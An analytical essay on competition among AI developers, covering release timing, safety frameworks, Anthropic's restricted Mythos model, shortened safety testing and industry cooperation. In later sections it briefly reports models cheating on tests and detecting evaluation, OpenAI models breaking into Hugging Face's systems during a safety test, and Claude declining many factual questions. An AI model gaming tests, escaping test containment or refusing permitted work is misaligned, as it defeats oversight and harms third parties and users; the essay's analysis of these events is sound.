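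In a leaked 2023 pitch deck for investors, Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Critics thought this contradicted what Amodei had told Moskovitz. Gwern pointed out that a company could hold a large lead in private while selling only products that matched its rivals', then release something better if a new competitor appeared. That would reconcile the two statements, but a rival that suspected such a plan would have little reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, long periods of hidden progress make restraint hard to sustain.

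The dispute became public when Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024. The company said the largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests, and it planned frequent updates over the next few months. Critics argued that Anthropic had misled people, either by exaggerating Opus's performance or by pushing the frontier after letting people think it wouldn't.

Defenders answered that Opus came out almost a year after GPT-4 and was only slightly better on most tests, except for a set of graduate-level science questions. On some measures it was worse than OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-4. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic AI made the right call* reviewed the accusations and concluded that Anthropic had not broken its deployment commitments, but accepted most of what the critics reported about private impressions.

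Much of the argument was about what Anthropic had meant. If it had promised never to release the best model available, it broke that promise with Claude 3, judging by its own account of the model, but if it had promised only not to advance the frontier by much, it probably kept its word. Nobody has produced a written promise of either kind. A commitment this vague does little to slow a race, because rivals can't tell whether the company is keeping it. It also isn't a very credible signal of restraint, since Anthropic could drop it without admitting that anything had changed.

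*Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, another LessWrong post, considered whether the launch would make rivals less careful. In its hypothetical, OpenAI responds by releasing its next model three months early. The post argued that OpenAI would probably cut that time from safety testing and product development rather than training, because the model would need to beat Claude 3. Its greater concern was the precedent this would set for later, more dangerous models.

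OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3, but GPT-5 didn't appear until August 2025. These dates don't clearly show that Claude 3 led OpenAI to release its next major model earlier. OpenAI's original schedule isn't public, so Claude 3 could have moved the release up by three months or not at all.

Anthropic no longer trails its competitors, whatever its policy was in 2022. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reported in November that the company had launched the new models during a price war and priced them 20 per cent below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, which also covers Claude Fable 5.2, shows the company's models ahead of OpenAI's on every test where it gives results for both.

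### The race to the top

Anthropic replies to its critics that a developer at the frontier can improve how its rivals behave. In September 2023 it published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development and release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. The company hoped other labs would adopt similar policies and start a "race to the top", competing to be safer. During the Claude 3 dispute, an employee said that Anthropic's strategy now centred on this policy, and that the company would write commitments that kept it from contributing to catastrophic risk, then develop and release whatever those commitments allowed.

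The reply replaces staying behind the frontier, which limits the pressure a company puts on rivals, with following a safety framework, which limits the danger from the company's own models but may increase that pressure. The exchange is justified only if Anthropic's example changes other companies' behaviour more than its products speed them up.

Some evidence suggests that other developers imitated Anthropic's framework. OpenAI published its own in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) points out that all three companies now define levels of capability at which a model needs extra safeguards or must stay private. But the sequence doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the later frameworks, because governments were asking for such policies in the same period.

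A company can write a framework without losing any customers, provided that its models stay below the thresholds. Slowing down costs far more, and neither OpenAI nor Google copied Anthropic's earlier reluctance to release. A race to the top is therefore more plausible for testing and disclosure than for slowing down. It also depends on the leader keeping to its own standard under pressure, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its framework a binding commitment to halt development. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes a critic who said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing.

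### Announcing a model without releasing it

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic again withheld a model from general release, this time publicly. It announced Claude Mythos Preview and the security flaws the model had found, but offered access only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's system card attributes the decision not to release the model generally to its "large increase in capabilities".

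Press counts of the first participants vary. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* gives 11 organisations, while Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* gives nearly 50 partners. The lower count may include only the main participants. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

The restriction cost Anthropic sales to the general public, but the company said participants would still pay $25 per million tokens (short fragments of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. The announcement also attracted a great deal of attention. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares this with the way OpenAI promoted GPT-2 while withholding the full model, but accepts that Anthropic's caution may have been justified. Willison, who wasn't given access, found the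 risks credible and the trade-off reasonable.

Anthropic had combined limited access with heavy publicity, nearly the reverse of what OpenAI's forecasters had recommended for GPT-4. Limiting access avoided taking sales from rivals, but the publicity showed them that a competitor was ahead. Anthropic had good reason to publicise the danger, because software companies needed to know about it, but it could not warn them without also informing OpenAI.

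OpenAI responded within a week. On 14 April it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained for defensive security work. It also expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme in which users prove their identity to get fewer refusals. The Next Web describes this as effectively a direct response to Glasswing, but one that took a different approach by opening the model to thousands of verified defenders. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI had started the scheme in February, and OpenAI said it was preparing for more capable models of its own over the next few months. So the Mythos announcement probably affected the timing and scale of the expansion more than the idea.

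Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) interprets the rivalry more favorably, as the start of a more secure way to release dangerous models. That would be a kind of race to the top, since OpenAI was competing with Anthropic to supply defenders and both companies were checking who their users were.

Anthropic's technical lead didn't last long. On 7 May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. OpenAI was giving vetted defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer guardrails. A source told Axios that it was roughly on a par with Mythos, though Mythos narrowly beat it in one major test. A month is too short to develop such a model from scratch,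 so OpenAI must have been well into developing it before Anthropic's announcement. The restriction had no visible effect on how fast OpenAI caught up.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) reports that guardrails barred its use in risky areas such as cybersecurity. Vetted partners got a separate model, Mythos 5. Days earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber capabilities. The release is consistent with that statement if Fable 5 blocked security work broadly, which is easier than separating defenders from attackers. Competition from GPT-5.5 may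 have influenced the date, but Anthropic had said in April that it was developing safeguards for a wider release.

This division has become routine. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos, the less restricted version. Vetting hasn't kept such models out of the price war. Mythos 5.2 costs from $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, 68 per cent less than Mythos Preview did in April.

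### How long a head start helps

*The Oracle's Gambit*, published in July 2026, offers a reason to give defenders access first. To protect users, a software company has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for people to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. A better AI model speeds up both sides, but the attacker has fewer steps.

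Landolt and colleagues model this as a race in weekly rounds. In each round, each side attempts one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model it has. If a step has a 0.25 chance of success, it takes four weeks on average. The paper puts these chances at 0.31 for finding a flaw with Mythos Preview, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing one. With Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the corresponding figures are 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.29. Adding up the average waits for a single flaw, with one week to ship the patch, gives these times:

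| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the model to everyone makes patches arrive sooner but doubles the attacker's average lead, from about one and a half weeks to three. Giving it only to defenders puts them ahead of attackers, and they need that lead because users take about nine weeks to install a patch. These averages don't account for attackers who study a finished patch to work out what it repairs.

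In the full model, which includes that route, the developer weighs the benefit to defenders against the cost of keeping its product off the market. With two flaws, the best head start is 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which reduces attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per round compared with releasing to everyone at once. With one flaw, the best head start is usually about 12 rounds. Across different values for the uncertain probabilities, some head start was best in 95 per cent of cases for Mythos Preview, and in at least 80 per cent for each of three earlier transitions between models.

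The direction of the result is more reliable than the number of days. Landolt and colleagues had a panel of five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimate the probabilities from published test results. They had no public data on what delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values and chose one from the middle. A higher cost shortens the best head start. Mozilla's experience gives some practical support for the general idea. It used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

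The model covers attackers and defenders but has only one AI developer, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work. With a second developer, the first no longer controls how long the defenders' head start lasts. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from attackers for 168 days, but OpenAI had a model close to it after 30. If OpenAI had sold a version without safeguards to anyone, the head start would have ended then, and Anthropic would have had little reason to keep losing sales. OpenAI also vetted its users, so defenders kept some of their head start even though Anthropic had lost most of its lead.

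## Do rivals cut safety work after a competitor's launch?

In May 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week, then launched it a day before Google was due to present its latest Gemini models. This is the case since ChatGPT with the best evidence that a company compressed its safety work shortly before a rival's launch. Companies clearly hurried in later cases, but evidence that they skipped tests is much harder to find.

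| Competitor's launch | What OpenAI did | Gap | Documented effect on testing or safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini event, 14 May 2024 | Launched GPT-4o, 13 May | 1 day before | New safety tests done in one week |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | Launched o3-mini, 31 January | 11 days | None |
| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | Launched GPT-5.2, 11 December | 23 days | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted), 7 April 2026 | Announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, 14 April | 7 days | Fewer refusals, but only for vetted users |
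| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Delayed Astra, 7 August | 59 days | Later launch, stronger safeguards |

### GPT-4o's week of tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. Three people told The Washington Post for a July 2024 article that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

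A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but told the Post a week was enough. He had raised the problem with the company's leaders in April, and they had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. His team spent the last few weeks on dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

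The fallback plan addresses part of the criticism, because a bad test result would not have forced OpenAI to choose between a dangerous launch and a missed date. But the plan would not have helped if a week of testing was too short to reveal a problem.

The link to Google comes from lawsuits by families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's suicide; nobody in the Post's article mentions Google. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported one family's allegation that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, later complaints allege that he learned the date of Google's event and ordered a launch for the day before, compressing months of planned testing into a week. Another complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI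 Complaint* (2026), alleges that he "personally overruled his safety team".

The lawsuits and the Post's account are compatible only if Altman changed the date by April, when the preparedness team already knew that time would be short. Moving the launch by a few days in May couldn't have shortened testing by months. If the allegation is true, OpenAI was trying to launch before a rival it expected to launch, as in the models where each firm fears that the other will go first.

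### DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3

On 17 January 2025, Altman thanked outside researchers for safety-testing o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and said it would ship in about two weeks. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January. A week later Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", but OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, in line with the schedule he had given before R1's release. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes shorter tests at OpenAI that spring to competition from DeepSeek, but does not identify a release that OpenAI brought forward.

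Gemini 3 had a more visible effect. On 1 December 2025, 13 days after Google released it, Altman declared a "code red". "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he told staff, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI delayed other projects, including advertising, to work on the chatbot. 9to5Mac relayed a report by Tom Warren of The Verge that GPT-5.2 would arrive on 9 December. Warren's sources said OpenAI had originally planned to launch it later that month. OpenAI released it on 11 December.

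Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, writes that selected customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red. Simo and Warren could both be right if OpenAI released a finished model a week or two early.

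*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* mentions that some employees reportedly wanted a later release so that they could improve the model, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI would have used the extra time for safety or for other improvements. The projects OpenAI is known to have delayed were commercial. Simo said that GPT-5.2 was an improvement on "pretty much every dimension of safety", including how it handled users at risk of self-harm, but that was the company's own assessment on launch day.

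The emergency was also less unusual than it sounded, as OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had declared code reds before when it wanted staff to concentrate on one thing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that Altman later said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared. OpenAI had sped up over a threat that turned out to be smaller than it looked, as it had with the rumour about Anthropic in 2022.

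### From months to days

The most cited evidence on testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025. Eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, told the newspaper they now had "just days" for work that once took several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, the reasoning model OpenAI was about to release. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources blamed competition from Google, Meta and xAI in general, and did not tie the change to any one launch.

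The six months and the few days aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI didn't spend all of GPT-4's six months on tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two other complaints from the Financial Times report, which are harder to explain away because they concern what OpenAI tested. OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models for misuse, to see how much they could help someone build a biological weapon, but had done so only with older, weaker models. It also ran some tests on checkpoints, versions saved before development has finished, and then released a later version.

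OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Four days after the story broke, OpenAI built this approach into a new version of its safety framework. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for "scalable evaluations" suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". These are automated tests with a preset score that indicates a model may have become dangerous. OpenAI runs them on every model the framework covers. If the scores are low enough, an internal safety group can decide that nothing more is needed. The group can also order a "deep dive", which might involve expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

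Automating safety tests saves time without reducing safety only if the automated tests find what slower work would have found. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test designed around known dangers might now find those capabilities in an afternoon but still miss new ones.

Complaints continued in July 2026, when outside evaluators told Axios that they sometimes had days for testing where they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Several testers often shared a single connection to the model, and a usage cap ruled out large experiments.

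### Launches without a safety report

In spring 2025, two developers released models without the usual safety document. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published its safety report weeks later, according to a Fortune headline cited in Architecture & Governance's *Safety Versus Profits*. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and wouldn't get a system card.

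Both answers are partly reasonable. OpenAI did have more capable models than GPT-4.1, and the framework it published the next day covers "every frontier model" it plans to release, which excludes less capable ones. But each company chose the label that exempted its own model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models in the world when people began using it, even though Google called it an experiment.

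A developer may have run the tests without publishing a report, but the missing report still affects coordination. Rivals that can't see the results have to guess how careful the developer was, and doubt gives them more reason to rush.

### A rule that depends on rivals

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a system with a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability and lacks comparable protections. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. High means, for example, that a model could help someone with only basic training to make a known biological weapon.

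The framework attaches three conditions. OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to back that up, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

OpenAI stated the rule more bluntly in the blog post that introduced the framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements". That line drew much of the criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). The blog post mentions only a rival that releases a dangerous system, but the framework also covers a rival that develops one, so OpenAI could in principle adjust its requirements in response to an unreleased model.

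The reasoning behind the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little once the same help is available elsewhere. OpenAI itself judges whether that is true. It is true if the people its safeguards stop would switch to the other model, but not if OpenAI's model is more capable or easier to get, because looser safeguards would then allow attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

The third condition prevents the worst kind of spiral, in which developers keep undercutting one another's protections. If several developers adopt the same rule and one careless company releases a High-capability model with weak protections, the others are allowed to lower theirs almost to that level, but not below it. But the least careful developer would still set the standard for the whole industry.

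A rival's launch can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Under the framework, the safety group must consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, when it judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. That passage doesn't require a public announcement, so a reader watching for OpenAI to invoke the clause could miss a case where competitors' products had already made a weaker safeguard look acceptable.

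### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original framework, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. According to Qi, Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Under the revised policy, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company will still delay a model that could be catastrophic, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

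Kaplan said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs kept going. This argument is strongest if rivals would keep the same pace whatever Anthropic did, because a pause would then only let companies that might be less careful take the lead. In Gan's model, however, the other labs slow down somewhat when one holds back, so one lab's restraint can help even if the others don't match it.

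Tegmark replied that the companies, by resisting regulation for years, had left any company that showed restraint to do so alone. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He doesn't really dispute that a company hurts itself by stopping alone, but he faults Anthropic and its competitors because they could have arranged for everyone to stop together.

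Events around the same time partly supported both sides. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut it off. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. That fits Kaplan's point that a rival will take up whatever a cautious company turns down. But Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so refusing helped the company, at least with consumers.

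No particular launch seems to have prompted the policy change, but the change makes Anthropic's future conduct more sensitive to launches. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival's safeguards are weak, whereas Anthropic's depends on how good the rival's models are, so even a carefully tested product could end a delay by showing that Anthropic had lost its lead. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. If every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, at most one would be waiting at any time, and in a close race none would. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, cutting corners is most dangerous when the race is close.

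### Launches that rivals did not rush to match

Some developers have delayed releases despite the competition. In July 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone its open-weight model to run more safety tests, although DeepSeek and Meta were already giving away model weights. OpenAI had a particular reason to be careful because it could not recall the weights after release. It released the model on 5 August.

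OpenAI's delay of Astra in 2026 is a stronger counterexample. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had postponed the model's release because it feared hackers could use it to outmatch human defenders. OpenAI held back this flagship product even though its closest competitor, Anthropic, had been selling Claude Fable 5 for two months. OpenAI also paused part of its training in August and began rewriting its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing costs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classed Astra as the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capabilities and announced stronger safeguards, rather than asking for OpenAI to be judged by a rival's lower standard.

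An accident changed OpenAI's behaviour. In July, during a safety test, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July and stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems. With both companies in trouble, each probably had less to fear from slowing down. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guaranteed either company would give itself enough time before moving on.

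These delays show that developers sometimes stay cautious despite a competitor's product, but not that a launch can make rivals more careful. The nearest example of a launch having that effect is OpenAI's response to Claude Mythos Preview, when it widened access to its cybersecurity model but checked who the users were.

### Release dates, markets and expert opinion

GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days after that. These shorter gaps may not reflect an accelerating race, because both releases were smaller updates than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. OpenAI also gives a technical reason for more frequent releases in its framework, saying that reasoning methods can add new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm".

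Short gaps between different companies' launches are even less informative, because there are now so many launches. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, lists 47 major releases between late 2022 and the summer of 2025, or about one every three weeks. If they had come at random at that rate, the chance that at least one fell in the 23 days before any given date would be

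1 − e^(−23/21) ≈ 0.67

Even if developers did not react to each other's launches, a new model would follow another release within 23 days about two-thirds of the time, and within seven days 28 per cent of the time. Without the reports that OpenAI changed its release date, the 23-day gap between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 would be very weak evidence that the timing was a reaction.

Björkegren studies how bond yields move around these releases. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points in the 15 trading days on either side of the typical closed release. They rose by about as much around open-weight releases, and the effect roughly disappeared when all the releases were pooled. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to have different economic consequences, though Björkegren warns that the sample is small and other explanations are possible. The estimates also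 depend on release dates being unrelated to anything else that moves yields.

Share prices respond to launches as well. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured each company's exposure to AI by how closely its shares had moved with growth in AI use. They took the usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. Over the five days around a release by a frontier developer, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7 per cent. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the difference to 0.9 per cent, which was only weakly significant. Releases by other developers had less effect.

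This suggests that frontier launches give investors information about AI's value, which is one way a launch could make competitors more eager to win. But most of the companies in the study don't build AI, and exposure was highest in retail. Neither study measures whether a developer tested less, shared less or abandoned an agreement. A share price could rise after a launch because investors expect a damaging race, or because they expect AI companies to compete less intensely.

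*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5.

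The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics within five years at 16.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical countermeasures in place, competitive dynamics was no longer among the five risks they rated above 10 per cent, although all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent.

Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and theLATTER is a much lower threshold. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The definition of racing also includes development, deployment and competition between states, so the answers can't show how much of the danger the experts would attribute to product launches. The study does show that worry about racing is widespread among people who work on AI risk, but that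 worry could rest on the same few widely read stories about OpenAI.

### Why the cases are only suggestive

All five responses in the opening table are OpenAI's. OpenAI has the best-known product and has lost many employees who were willing to talk, so reporters and plaintiffs have learned more about its deadlines than about other developers'. They also had reason to look for haste, since a safety test that ran on schedule after a rival's launch wouldn't make the news. A fair comparison would need the testing record for every major model, including those released when no competitor was close, and no developer has published such a record.

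Most of the insiders are anonymous, which makes it hard to judge what they saw or whether they had a grievance. Those who have spoken openly tend to blame the company's priorities. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in 2026. He said the company's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Neither quotation mentions a competitor's launch, and a company can also hurry because of its investors, its own announcements or its executives' ambitions.

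Testing time is also a poor measure of safety. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and detect when they are being evaluated. Extra weeks of testing won't help much if a model behaves well only because it has detected the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model can now do harm before launch, during training or internal testing.

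The Hugging Face breach was that kind of harm. Months before OpenAI's models went rogue, two employees warned executives that security was inadequate, according to a New York Times report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The deadline does seem to have reduced safety somewhat, but a longer test under the same weak security would only have given the models more time to get out.

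## Has cooperation grown despite the launches?

Between ChatGPT's release and December 2026, AI developers kept launching products, but they also signed common standards, set up a body for exchanging warnings, tested one another's models and began to discuss limits on the speed of AI development. No developer has yet bound itself to a limit that its rivals share.

| Step | What it asked of the companies | A launch shortly before it |
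|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Nothing | Google's Bard in 180 countries, 10 May |
| White House commitments, 21 July 2023 | Safety tests before release | Meta's Llama 2, 18 July |
| Seoul commitments, 21 May 2024 | A published safety framework | GPT-4o, 13 May |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests, 27 August 2025 | Letting a rival look for faults | GPT-5, 7 August |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Outside evaluators and board oversight | OpenAI's personal assistant, the same day |
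| OpenAI's figures on its own progress, 22 November 2026 | Showing rivals where it stood | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November |

Major releases are so frequent that almost any date has one nearby, so these pairings are not evidence that one event caused the other. They do show that developers can cooperate even when the market is busy.

### Statements and standards

The first big proposal after ChatGPT was one of the most demanding. On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's launch, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no leading developer paused.

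A company that paused would have had to trust competitors that had not promised to do the same. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, but nobody had a way to verify one. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared. OpenAI could have complied most easily, since Altman said in April that it wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. But he did not commit to a pause, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where one was needed.

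In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a different reason for having rejected a slowdown in 2023. He writes that nobody could say then what researchers would do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is convenient for someone who didn't pause, but it explains how he could oppose a slowdown then and demand one later.

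In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a non-binding, one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's leaders went further that month, suggesting in *Governance of superintelligence* that developers might agree to limit how much the frontier advances each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. This was more than three years before the 2026 debate about such a limit, and OpenAI released GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Astra in between without one.

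Written standards came next. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect unreleased weights and share information about risks. Nine more signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average was about 50 per cent overall and 17 per cent for protecting weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, where secrecy can be sensible, but rivals can't rely on precautions they can't see.

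The Frontier Model Forum, founded the same month, is the only standing body in which the main American developers work together on safety. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024. The Forum has published guidance on safety frameworks and testing, and it helped create a research fund of more than $10 million, about a thousandth of Microsoft's reported investment in OpenAI that year. Its most substantial achievement is probably an agreement among members, announced in March 2025, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

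Competition doesn't seem to have interrupted this work. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, published in December 2025, describes working with other labs through the Forum on a common understanding of how attackers might misuse AI. OpenAI was then in its "code red" over Gemini 3, and it launched GPT-5.2 a day later. The company expected that criminals could misuse any frontier model, so it could benefit from a rival's warning even while trying to win customers back from that rival.

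At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a stronger promise. Each would publish a framework setting thresholds for intolerable risks, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris the following February. By March 2025 the number of signatories had grown to twenty, and the evaluation group METR counted twelve published frameworks. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, and then missed its own date for the final version.

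More than half of the companies therefore produced the required documents roughly on time. But each company set its own thresholds and could change them, as OpenAI and Anthropic later did. It has also been hard for outsiders to check whether companies keep their promise not to deploy dangerous models, because a company that shelves one has no obligation to disclose it.

### Rivals testing each other's models

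In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude on many measures. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but made more things up.

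OpenAI and Anthropic both published findings that embarrassed them, which is more than the Seoul commitments required, and they did so in a month when relations were poor. Wired reported on 1 August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. GPT-5 came out six days later, so the tests of OpenAI's models were already a generation out of date when they were published. The exercise shows that two companies can keep a safety project separate from a commercial dispute, but it had no power to delay either company's next product.

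On 5 December 2026 the same two companies issued a joint statement on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They told the US government first, withheld the details and brought forward their own moves to newer encryption. Publishing the method would have been powerful advertising for either company, but it would also have endangered that company's own systems and customers, and a government was watching. Holding back was therefore a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead in AI would have been. Each company could also easily see whether the other had kept quiet.

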